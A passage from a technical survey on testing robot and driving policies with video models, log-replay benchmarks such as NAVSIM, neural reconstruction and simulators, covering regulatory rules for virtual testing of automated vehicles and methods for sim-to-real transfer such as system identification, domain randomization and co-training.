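One way to test a video model is to start it from the first frame of a recording, feed in the recorded actions and compare the generated video with the real one. Jeon and colleagues did this with 256 recordings of 20 seconds each. In their model's videos, the brightness of a typical pixel was off by about 15% of the full range. Averages over pixels mostly reflect the background, so the test should also compare outcomes, such as whether a cup ended up in a bowl. The model has failed if its images are no closer to the real ones than a video that just repeats the first frame.

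**Replaying actions that failed**, such as attempts in which the gripper closed beside the cup or dropped it, measures how often the video model wrongly shows the robot succeeding. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations is particularly prone to this error. About a fifth of the recordings in DROID are failures, and Guo and colleagues consider them crucial, but many kinds of failure are still missing. If none of 30 failed attempts turns into a success, the true rate of false successes could still be as high as about 10%. Replaying successful attempts shows how often the model wrongly makes a good grasp fail.

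To test whether a video model keeps a place consistent, a developer can turn the camera away and back, drive around a block, or close a drawer and reopen it, then check whether the same things are there. Chou and colleagues show a route through San Juan that returns to its start after about a thousand frames, but they don't report how often such returns succeed. A model can also pass this test with an invented street, as long as the street stays the same. For a real place, the developer should also compare the view with a photograph.

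**Longer rollouts.** The replay test is worth repeating at 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds to find when the outcomes stop matching, because a good result on short videos is weak evidence of a good result on longer ones. In Guo and colleagues' 10-second test, an older model called IRASim had an FVD of 138, not far behind Ctrl-World's 97. In Jeon and colleagues' 20-second test, IRASim had an FVD of 1,607 and Ctrl-World 190. The two tests used different recordings and camera views, but IRASim clearly did much worse on the longer videos. The robot tests in Ctrl-World, RoboWorld and Veo lasted between 8 and 30 seconds, whereas a delivery robot may drive for many minutes before it reaches the café.

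## Testing driving systems on recorded roads

A video model generates most of what a robot sees, but driving developers can rely more on recordings, because cars with cameras and laser scanners have recorded a great deal of real traffic. A recorded drive, or log, contains the sensor readings, the car's path and the movements of everyone around it. However, the log shows exactly what would happen only if the tested car repeats the recorded drive.

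### One metre off the recorded path

Suppose a car recorded at 50 km/h moved from the right-hand lane to the left-hand one, and a tested policy starts from the same moment with its heading one degree too far to the right. After four seconds and 56 metres, the tested car is about a metre to the right of the recorded path. The recorded car was 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane, with 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so about 15 centimetres of the tested car is still in the lane it was leaving.

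No camera recorded the view from one metre to the side. An object 10 metres ahead should appear almost 6 degrees away from its place in the recorded image, but an object 50 metres ahead should move by only about 1 degree, so a program can't recreate the view by sliding the whole picture sideways. New things may also come into view. If the corner of a stationary lorry on the left is 10 metres ahead, the one-metre shift uncovers a strip about a metre wide at a distance of 20 metres, where a pedestrian could be standing.

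The other drivers are a separate problem, because they reacted to the recorded car. Suppose a driver in the old lane was 12 metres behind, at the same speed, and began to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared when the lane cleared. In a replay, that car accelerates even though the tested car is still partly in the way, and reaches the tested car's bumper after 4.9 seconds. A real driver would probably have waited. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If a driver in the left lane braked to let the recorded car in, the replayed driver will brake for the tested car even if the tested car never signals.

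### Comparing a plan with the log

The simplest test runs the policy on recorded images and measures how far its planned path is from the one the car took. The usual measures are the average and final displacement errors. Suppose the planned path drifts steadily to the right of the recorded one over eight points half a second apart, and ends 1 metre away. The average error is then 0.56 metres and the final error is 1 metre. A path that drifted equally far to the left would have the same errors, even if there was a lorry on that side.

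This test uses only recorded data, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed the plan. A good score also doesn't show that the policy used its cameras. *NAVSIM* (2024) points out that in most recorded frames the car just continues what it was doing, so "blind" policies that receive only the car's past path had matched the best results on older tests.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares displacement error with closed-loop scores in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and finds no correlation across seven driving methods. With only seven methods, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval from −0.75 to 0.75 by Fisher's method. But the study also cites earlier work that found no meaningful correlation, so a developer has little reason to choose a policy by its displacement error.

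### Short continuations from the log

NAVSIM, the benchmark introduced in the 2024 paper, carries out a driving policy's plan in a simple simulation. It uses about 103,000 recorded samples for training and 12,000 for testing. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), the policy can use the last 1.5 seconds of data from eight cameras and laser scanners, and it outputs a plan of eight points covering the next four seconds. According to *BLUE* (2026), a controller then steers a simplified model of the car along the planned path, updating ten times a second, while other road users follow their recorded paths. The policy gets no new images during the simulation and can't change its plan.

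The score in the first version of NAVSIM is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC scores the tested car on avoiding collisions that are its fault, and DAC on staying in the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Suppose the drifting car hits nothing, stays on the road, drives comfortably and scores 0.9 for progress. With a TTC score of 1, its total is 0.96. If it drifts so close to another car that TTC is 0, the total falls to 0.54. An at-fault collision reduces the total to 0. Unlike displacement error, this score depends on what is beside the recorded path.

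The four-second limit can hide both false and real collisions. In the example, the replayed driver is still 4 metres behind after four seconds, so the test ends before the false collision. It would also end before a real collision at 4.9 seconds.

Policies now score close to the top of this scale. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its planner, DrivoR, beat every method it was compared with and came close to human level. Scores this high make it hard to tell the best policies apart, as also happened with the LoCoBot agents' simulated success rates.

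The second version of NAVSIM adds one round of feedback through a method called pseudo-simulation. After its first four-second plan, the policy receives synthetic images from shifted and rotated positions and plans another four seconds. For example, a position one metre to the right of the recorded path would test whether the policy steers back or drifts further. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these follow-up images depend on what the policy did in the first stage. The new score also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

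### Whether short tests predict longer ones

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares scores from two four-second stages with scores from eight seconds of closed-loop driving in another simulator, nuPlan. The scores agreed strongly across a broad range of planners, especially learned ones. Ideally, the team wanted the two sets of scores to have a linear relationship that needs no correction for scale or bias, which is a stricter standard than a high Pearson correlation.

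The results for the first version of NAVSIM are less encouraging. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares its scores with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 routes and 44 types of interactive scenario. Methods with higher NAVSIM scores tended to do better on Bench2Drive too, but some pairs ranked in the opposite order. The study attributes these reversals to the trade-off between safety and progress. For instance, a policy that hesitates before every merge loses only a few points in a four-second test, but over a whole route its delays can add up until it runs out of time.

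However, the two benchmarks differ in their images as well as in feedback. NAVSIM uses photographs of real streets and CARLA uses computer graphics, so a method could change rank because it performs badly on one kind of image.

Both studies also compare one simulated score with another, so they show whether a test that needs less computation can replace one that needs more, but not whether either test predicts how a system drives on a real road.

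### Rebuilding the street

*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) tests planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds streets from camera images with Gaussian splatting. After each decision, HUGSIM moves the tested car and the surrounding vehicles, then draws the next view from the reconstructed scene. Its score multiplies progress along the route by ratings for safety and comfort, so dangerous driving lowers the score even if the car finishes the route. The planners had trained only on NAVSIM data, so this tests whether they can handle an unfamiliar simulator as well as unfamiliar situations.

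AlpaSim also uses neural rendering, in which a network or a fitted scene model draws the sensor images. In the lane-change example, such a simulator can draw the lane markings and the lorry from a metre to the right. It has a record of the area behind the lorry only if a camera captured it at another moment. Otherwise, it has to leave a hole or fill it with a guess. Any side of a moving car that never faced a camera is also a guess.

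The errors tend to grow with distance from the recorded path, as Han and colleagues found in their reconstructions of long drives. A policy that drifts therefore receives worse images, which may make it drift further, and the tester could mistake this effect for poor driving. One check is to take a policy known to drive well, start it at several sideways offsets from the recorded path, and note where its performance begins to fall.

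### Predicting the other drivers

Better images don't solve the problem of the driver behind. A simple solution is a traffic rule. In the intelligent driver model, a standard formula in traffic simulation, a car following another at the same speed accelerates by

a = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − ((s₀ + vT)/s)²]

Here v is its speed, v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s is the gap to the car in front, s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap and T is the preferred time gap. Suppose v is 14 metres per second, v₀ is 20, s is 12 metres, s₀ is 2 metres, T is 1.5 seconds and a_max is 1 metre per second squared. The driver brakes at 2.9 metres per second squared. But if the program ignores the tested car because most of it is in the next lane, the driver accelerates at about 0.8 metres per second squared. The outcome depends on whether the program counts 15 centimetres of overlap as being in the way, which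 the formula doesn't specify.

A model trained on recorded traffic predicts each road user's next movement from the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. Those recordings may include many half-finished lane changes, so the model can predict that some drivers slow down while others squeeze past. However, the recordings mostly show people reacting to other people, and contain little about how drivers respond to a computer-driven car that stops halfway across a lane marking.

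Such a model is also hard to check, because a log records only one reaction to each situation. A tester can compare real and simulated drivers across many similar lane changes that were not in the training data, measuring how often they give way, how much room they leave and how hard they brake. A match on ordinary lane changes is only weak evidence that the model reproduces how drivers react to unusual ones.

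### Generating the road

*DriveArena* (2024) was an early closed-loop driving simulator with generated images. The most prominent recent example is the Waymo World Model, which the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced in February. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar (distance readings from a laser scanner). In one simulation, Waymo's driving system avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation follows a real event at first, then switches to generated images.

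The data is recorded up to the switch, and the network predicts everything after it, so developers can test events that no car has filmed. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that ordinary simulations are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", whereas the new model can simulate situations the fleet never observed.

Rare events are also the hardest to check. If the generated vehicle swerves away too readily, the test makes the driving system look safer than it is. Testers can look for such errors by starting the model from recordings of real near misses, switching to generated images a few seconds before the critical moment, and comparing the generated outcomes with the real ones over many events.

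When a reconstruction uses a separate traffic model, a tester can look for the cause of a failure by replacing only that model and rendering the images the same way. This is harder when one network generates both the images and the traffic.

| Method | Recorded | Invented | What the one-metre drift changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a plan with the log | Images, traffic and the path driven | Nothing | The distance from the path |
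| First version of NAVSIM | Images and traffic | Four seconds of the tested car's motion | The car's position and its risk of collision |
| Pseudo-simulation | The first images | The images for the second stage | One later set of images |
| Reconstruction with replayed traffic | Surfaces that a camera saw, and traffic | Hidden surfaces and new views | Every later image |
| Reconstruction with reactive traffic | Surfaces that a camera saw | Hidden surfaces, new views and drivers' reactions | Every later image and the traffic |
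| Generated scene | The opening of the event | Everything after the switch | Whatever the network predicts |

### What regulators accept

A company that wants to sell driverless vehicles has to convince a regulator that its simulated results are credible, in what regulators call a credibility assessment. Under the UN's guidance, the assessment covers whether results carry over to real-world performance and how the company manages its models, according to Siemens, which sells simulation tools. In July 2024, regulators received a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), to turn the UN's guidelines into binding provisions on virtual testing.

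The EU already had binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate in set areas or on fixed routes between hubs, as well as automated parking. The European Commission has since amended it, so applicants need the consolidated version of 24 March 2026. Under the original text, a manufacturer may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations".

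The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. If the vehicle can change lanes, these include merging into an occupied lane and reacting to another vehicle that moves into the same space. Other tests involve a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a vehicle in front that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more.

The regulation defines closed-loop testing as testing in which simulated objects respond to the driving system. Its example of open-loop testing is a system interacting with a recorded traffic situation. Replayed traffic is therefore open-loop, even when the simulator renders new images at every step. A manufacturer could still use replayed traffic to test whether the system detects a cyclist, but the results would be poor evidence that the system can merge safely.

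The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation (document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

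Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. It doesn't apply to manufacturers directly. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country is expected to start the process of bringing some or all of the regulation into national law, and a country that can't must explain why in writing.

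Both texts rely less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case, Japan's representative explained in session reports quoted by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The draft global regulation used the performance of a competent and careful human driver as its standard and required manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests were credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

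The draft set no minimum level of fidelity. Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that quality must be proportionate to the risk and that manufacturers must explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for the simulation company rFpro, which benefits if manufacturers buy more simulation, but the lack of a fixed threshold is consistent with the EU's approach.

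In September 2026, the UN's working party was still revising its guidance on interpreting the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations left questions about credibility levels, uncertainty and safety margins unresolved.

### Before simulated kilometres count

The 2022 EU text gives the most detailed account of what a manufacturer must show. The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the authority may audit. The right-hand column applies the main requirements to the lane change.

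| The manufacturer must | For the simulated lane change |
|---|---|
| State what the simulator is for, its assumptions and its limits | List the speeds, gaps, weather and sideways offsets it covers, and say whether other drivers react |
| Keep every version used for approval and trace each result to its set-up | Save the scene, the traffic model and the driving software together |
| Measure the variability of random models and be able to repeat a run exactly | Save the random seed as well as the version of any generating network |
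| Check the code, estimate numerical errors and find the most influential inputs | Vary tyre friction, steering delay and the other driver's reaction time |
| Compare the simulator with reality and justify the accepted error | Compare speeds, time to collision and the start of braking with track measurements |
| Estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins | Require more clearance in simulation than on the road |
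| Show that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent | Document their training on its limits |

The manufacturer chooses how much error to accept, but has to justify that choice for the test's purpose. An error of 30 centimetres may not matter for route choice, but it is twice the overlap in the lane-change example.

The rules also allow a manufacturer to validate the sensor, vehicle and traffic models separately. For a lane change, a test of the whole system is more convincing, because small errors can combine. A slightly late detection and a slightly slow steering response might each be within tolerance but together cause a collision.

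A paired track test can supply the safety margin. Suppose a team runs the same lane changes on a track and in its simulated copy, and measures the smallest clearance each time. The simulated clearance is too large by 0.2 metres on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.3 metres. If the team wants at least 0.5 metres of real clearance in 95% of cases, and the differences follow a bell curve, it needs a simulated clearance of

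0.5 + 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.19 metres

With only a few track runs, the average and standard deviation are uncertain, so the margin should be larger. The margin also applies only to conditions like those on the track. A team that validated its simulator on dry asphalt can't use the same margin for a wet road, however many kilometres it simulates there.

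## Training in simulation and moving to the robot

When a policy trained in simulation fails on the robot, more training in the same simulator may only fit the policy more closely to the simulator's errors. It takes the least effort to first find which part of the reality gap causes the failure, then fix the simulator where that is easy, train the policy to tolerate the remaining errors, and finally add real data. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a similar sequence and advise repeating it, adjusting the simulator and retraining after each real test.

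### Replaying the same commands

A policy's success rate doesn't show whether bad images or bad physics caused its failures. Replay, as in the earlier tests with a plush toy and a rope, separates the two by taking the policy and its images out of the test. The developer records the commands sent to the real robot's motors and the positions the joints reached, then sends the same commands to the simulated robot from the same starting position. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

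E = (1/T) Σ_t ‖s_t^sim − s_t^real‖²

where s_t is the state of the robot at step t, such as its joint angles, and T is the number of steps.

The pattern of the errors is often more useful than their average because it can help identify the cause. If the real motor lags 50 milliseconds behind the simulated one, a joint turning at 30 degrees per second will be 1.5 degrees behind, and the error will double at twice the speed, whereas a badly calibrated joint is off by the same angle at any speed. If the gripper is 70 centimetres from the shoulder, an error of 1.5 degrees at the shoulder moves it by 1.8 centimetres, enough to miss the handle of a cup.

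The next step is to replay commands that move an object. *RoboColiseum* (2026) keeps separate parameters for the robot, the objects and the cameras, so a tester can check each group. If the arm follows the right path but the object slips or tips differently, the error is probably in the object's mass, shape or friction.

However, *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact in an object replay and turn a real success into a simulated failure. Its program therefore shifts the object by up to a centimetre in each direction, varies its rotation and tries again, for up to eight attempts. This is a reasonable way to produce successful simulated recordings, but it could hide faulty physics, since a simulator with the wrong friction might also succeed once in eight attempts. A developer looking for errors should record how many attempts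 succeed.

If the replays match, the developer can test the simulator's images by photographing a real scene, rendering the same scene and comparing the policy's output actions for the two images.

| Observation | Probable cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated arm leaves the real path with an empty gripper | Motor delay, joint friction or controller settings | Fit these parameters to recordings |
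| The arm matches but the object moves differently | The object's mass, shape, friction or starting position | Measure and weigh the object |
| Replays match, but the policy acts differently on real and rendered images | Appearance or camera position | Align the cameras, vary the images or use depth |
| Everything matches, but the policy fails with new objects or places | Too little variety in training | Add scenes and objects |

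### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means fitting the simulator's physical parameters to measurements. If ξ stands for the parameters, the aim is to find

ξ* = argmin_ξ Σ_t ‖s_t^sim(ξ) − s_t^real‖²

A program replays the recorded commands with many candidate values and keeps the values that give the smallest error. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) fits two controller gains, which set the joints' stiffness and damping, much as Li and colleagues did for SIMPLER. *REALM* (2025) copies the real robot's controller and fits 14 parameters for joint friction and motor inertia.

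The controller in simulation has to match the one on the robot before the fitting starts. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the same controller with the same gains in both. Even the point on each arm segment that the software used to convert gripper forces into joint torques made a difference. After fitting, the typical joint error was under 2 degrees, which is a good match, but an error of 2 degrees at the shoulder alone would still move a gripper 70 centimetres away by 2.4 centimetres.

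A simulator's parameters can fit recorded data well and still be wrong. Pushing a box slowly across a level table takes a force of μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass and g is gravitational acceleration. A simulated box with twice the real mass and half the real friction therefore fits a recording of the push as well as one with the correct values, and the error appears only when the robot lifts the box. Weighing the box solves the problem because, once the mass is known, the push determines the friction.

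Fitting also fails when the simulator lacks a mechanism. For example, no friction value will reproduce a drawer's soft-close damper at every speed. One remedy is a learned residual model, a network that predicts the simulator's remaining error and corrects for it. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one that corrects the forces on a fast-flying drone. Such a network needs recordings of the movements it will correct. Both the fitted simulator and the residual model become less accurate as the robot's motors and gears wear.

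### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, so that the real world resembles one more version. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the objective as minimising

L = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{x∼p(x|ξ)} ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The program draws simulator parameters ξ, such as the lighting or camera position, from a distribution p(ξ) and uses them to generate an observation x. The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action f(x) is from the correct action y, and training minimises the average loss over all draws.

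The developer has to choose a range for each parameter. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real value, and one that is too wide may leave no single action that works throughout. Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a 300-gram paper cup that collapses under 4 newtons. Each finger must press with at least mg/2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 2.5 newtons when μ is 0.6 and 4.9 newtons when it is 0.3, so no fixed grip works across that range. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, a grip of 3.8 newtons always works. *Tune to Learn* (2026) combines the two methods in this way in one experiment, varying parameters by no more than 10% around their fitted values.

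A policy with memory can handle a wider range of friction because it can estimate the friction from the results of its actions. For example, it might grip the cup lightly, detect that it is slipping and grip harder. In rapid motor adaptation, a method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, the policy trains with access to the true simulator parameters, and a second network learns to estimate their effects from recent movements.

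Jin and colleagues used more than 10,000 real trials of VLAs trained only in simulation to compare the effects of varying different parts of the simulation. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. Redrawing the parameters at every frame worked better than redrawing them once per rollout, perhaps because a constantly changing background taught the policy to ignore it. More realistic images and physics also helped, but with diminishing returns. The ranking of the factors may depend on the ranges chosen, since there is no common scale for comparing a change in table height with a change in lighting.

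### Giving the policy less to look at

Abstraction replaces raw images with a representation that differs less between simulation and reality, such as a depth image, a map or a set of 3D points. A simulator can calculate the distance to a wall much more easily than it can reproduce the wall's colour in evening light.

*Point Bridge* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms by representing the scene as 3D points. Trained on both simulated and real data, it did 61% better than an image-based policy when each policy learned one task, and 66% better when each learned several. The team suggests that the image-based policy had mixed results because their simulated and real scenes looked less alike than those in earlier studies. The advantage might be smaller, then, if the simulated scenes looked more like the real ones.

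Abstraction fails when it removes information the task needs. A depth image, for example, doesn't show the lettering on a café's sign. The policy also depends on whatever produces the representation. If a depth camera doesn't detect a glass door, the map will contain an opening where the door is.

### Three studies of robots finding their way

Three navigation studies from 2020 to 2022 tested these ideas on real robots. Their policies are old, but their experiments separate causes that can't be told apart from a success rate alone.

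In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) gave a wheeled robot 111 written instructions in an office that its policy had never seen. The policy had trained in the Matterport3D simulator, where it jumped between panoramas about 2 metres apart. In the office, standard navigation software drove the robot to each point the policy chose. A run succeeded if it ended within 3 metres of the goal.

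| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Simulated copy of the office | 55.9% |
| Simulated copy with pictures from the robot's cheaper camera | 49.5% |
| The same, after training with random changes in colour | 52.0% |
| Real robot with a prepared map and list of stopping points | 46.8% |
| Real robot without either | 22.5% |

The camera lowered the score by 6.4 points, and randomization recovered 2.5 of them. Moving to the real robot with a map lowered it by another 5.2 points, which the team attributes mainly to pictures being taken slightly away from the expected positions. The largest loss, 24.3 points, came from removing the map and the list of stopping points. A network then had to propose places to go, and it sometimes missed gaps between bookshelves that the robot could fit through and once sent the robot towards a spiral staircase. The policy's ability to interpret instructions transferred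 fairly well, but the simulator had supplied a list of safe moves, which is not available in real buildings.

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares three policies for a robot searching for an object such as a toilet or a potted plant. The modular policy labels objects in the camera image and puts them on a map with 5-centimetre cells. A network trained in simulation uses this map to choose where to search, and a conventional planner steers the robot there. The classical policy uses the same kind of map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area. In the end-to-end policy, one network chooses each movement directly from the camera images and their labels. The robot made 60 attempts with each policy across six homes.

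| Policy | Simulation benchmark | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 attempts in one home |

The paper's summary combines results from two versions of the end-to-end policy when it describes a fall from 77% to 23%. The version that ran in all six homes lost about half of its simulated success. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed every real attempt in the one home where it was tested. Across the four end-to-end versions, those with higher simulated scores never did better in that home, so a developer who chose by simulated score would have picked one of the worst.

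The images were a major cause. An object-labelling network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 in simulation but only 0.10 on real images, on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The modular policy avoided this problem because its labelling network was trained on real photographs and its search network received only the map.

Even the modular policy failed for different reasons in simulation and on the real robot. Five of its six real failures came from depth errors, for example at mirrors and televisions, whereas the simulator provided perfect depth. More than half of its simulated failures came from mislabelled objects, which caused no real failures. Its simulated success rate was roughly right, but a developer who used the simulated failures to decide what to improve would have worked on the wrong problem.

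### Why simpler motion transferred better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, simplified how the robot moved in simulation rather than what the policy saw. They trained policies to guide Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to a given point. In the detailed version, the simulator calculated the forces in the legs 240 times a second. In the simple version, the policy chose a speed and direction, and the simulator moved the robot to its new position once a second without simulating the legs.

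On the real robot, policies trained with simple motion reached the goal in all 15 attempts. Policies trained with detailed motion succeeded in 40% of attempts when trained in the simulator Habitat and about 67% when trained in iGibson. The difference is large, although the tests covered only five routes in one office lobby, with three training runs per method.

The team gives two explanations. First, the detailed simulator's walking controller differed from the one Boston Dynamics had built into Spot, so the policies learned to handle leg movements that differed from the real robot's. Second, simulating simple motion was much faster. In a separate comparison with a different simulated robot, three days of simple training gave the policy about ten times as much experience as seven days of detailed training. We can't tell from the real trials how much each factor contributed.

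The team improved the simple simulator further with a small amount of data from the robot. They recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded speeds and the speeds Spot reached, then added similar errors during training. Success stayed at 100%, and SPL rose from 0.83 to 0.89 because the robot took more direct routes.

This result is consistent with the evidence for realistic images. The policies trained in scans of more than 1,000 real buildings, which the team never simplified. They used depth images, so colour and lighting didn't affect them. The experiment shows that a simulator can leave out leg forces when a reliable controller on the robot handles them. In the street scenes of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, the robot steered using camera images, and policies trained on crude images failed every real-world attempt.

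### Adding real data

In PolaRiS, co-training on a mixture of simulated and real data prepares policies for a simulated test. Here the aim is better performance on the robot. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, use the weighted loss

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where L_sim and L_real measure how badly the policy imitates the simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the chance that a training example comes from simulation. Some papers reverse the symbols, so a developer copying a published ratio should check which dataset α refers to. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same convention as Maddukuri and colleagues, and treats α = 1 as training without real data.

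The best mix can be almost entirely simulated. Maddukuri and colleagues had 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a humanoid moving a cup. Training with 99% simulated data (α = 0.99) gave 95% success, while an equal mix did worse. Raising α to 0.999 reduced success to 60%. If the demonstrations are equally long, training on an equal mix samples each real one 50 times as often as each simulated one, so the policy may memorise the real ones. At α = 0.99, it samples each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one.

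Across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with co-training. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rose from 52.4% to 79.8%. Success at moving the cup fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated camera's position no longer roughly matched the real one's.

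Simulated data help most when real data are scarce. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot that pushed a T-shaped block to a target. Adding simulated data raised successes from 2 to 14 out of 20 with 10 real demonstrations, and from 10 to 19 with 50. With 150, the policy already succeeded every time without simulated data. The results with simulated data come from the best of several mixtures of real and simulated data, so they slightly overstate the benefit.

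### When matching images hurts

In further experiments, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world. They found that co-training worked less well when images from the two simulators looked exactly the same. The physics still differed, so the policy needed different actions in each simulator, but the images no longer showed which one it was in. Adding a label that identified the simulator improved performance.

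Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain this with a formula for the influence of the real data on an action:

ŵ = w p_real / [w p_real + (1 − w) p_sim]

Here w is the share of real data in training, and p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current situation and the candidate action match the real and simulated examples. If w is 0.1 and the robot's images resemble only the real examples, p_sim is close to 0 and ŵ is close to 1, so the simulated data has little effect on the policy's action. If the policy can't distinguish real images from simulated ones, p_real and p_sim may be equal. ŵ is then only 0.1, and the policy will often copy an action that suits the simulator. Co-training works best between these extremes, when the policy treats real and simulated situations as similar but still distinguishes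 them. Combining a training method that brings the two closer with one that keeps them distinguishable raised success by about 20%.

### A closer look at one mixture

*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested which improvements to a simulator make co-training more effective. A robot hand had to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 52% of 50 real trials, and adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate to 86%.

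The team made four versions of the simulated data. They either calibrated the cameras and fitted the robot's controllers or used approximate values, and they either adapted the simulated movements from human demonstrations or generated them with a motion planner. Calibration raised the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, and using human demonstrations raised it by 10. Even the version with neither reached 58%. The difference between 52% and 86% is too large to be due to chance, but the team acknowledges that many of the smaller differences are uncertain.

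The test also favoured co-training. In 26 of the 50 trials, the lighting, belt speed or objects differed from those in the real demonstrations, but the simulated data included such changes. This is a fair test of whether simulation can fill known gaps in real data, but it is less informative about changes that nobody thought to simulate.

In one trial, the robot approached an object much as a human operator would, missed it, then chased it along the belt with a fast movement typical of the simulated data. The real demonstrations contained few such recoveries because the team had discarded failed attempts. Other policies, mainly those trained without calibration or human-like movement, picked up the object but failed to release it.

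The team's own pretrained model reached 90% with 100 real demonstrations and the best simulated data, which was at least as good as its result with 1,000 real demonstrations alone. If that holds for other tasks, simulation could replace most of the demonstrations an operator has to give. The study covers only one task, and most of its authors work for Industrial Next, which supplied the robot and the model.

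Other recent results are less favourable. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), which describes a humanoid that walks and handles objects, a policy trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials on one task, fewer than a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The team suspects that remaining differences between simulated and real images limited the benefit of mixing them. More data of the same kind also can't help a policy that is unable to learn the contacts a task involves. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), more simulated data raised one policy's success from 30% to 50% on a difficult task, but another policy, ACT, stayed at 0% on two tasks with every mixture.

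### How well current policies transfer

Recent results vary widely by type of task:

| Task | Training | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a pavement among pedestrians, in *SidewalkBench* | Existing model with extra training in simulation | 40%, up from 0% |
| Walking and handling objects, in *Zero-HLM* | 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations per task | 32 of 60 trials |
| Sorting objects from a conveyor belt, in the study by Liu and colleagues | 100 real and about 1,500 simulated demonstrations | 86% |
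| Picking up and placing objects, in *MolmoB0T* | 1.7 million simulated demonstrations | 79.2% |
| Opening doors, in *MolmoB0T* | Simulated demonstrations only | 2 of 9 trials |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. But they show that large-scale simulation can now produce useful image-based policies for robot arms, despite the failures of Gervet and colleagues' end-to-end policies in 2022. They also show that navigation doesn't transfer easily when people are in the way.

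Walking has the strongest record of transferring from simulation to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots at once with enabling four-legged robots to walk robustly over difficult ground and, more recently, with producing controllers for two-legged robots. Several differences between walking and handling objects help to explain why walking transfers more readily.

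Many walking policies use joint and motion sensors instead of cameras, so differences in appearance between simulation and the real world can't affect them. These differences can affect a policy for a robot arm, which usually has to find an unfamiliar object in a camera image before it can act.

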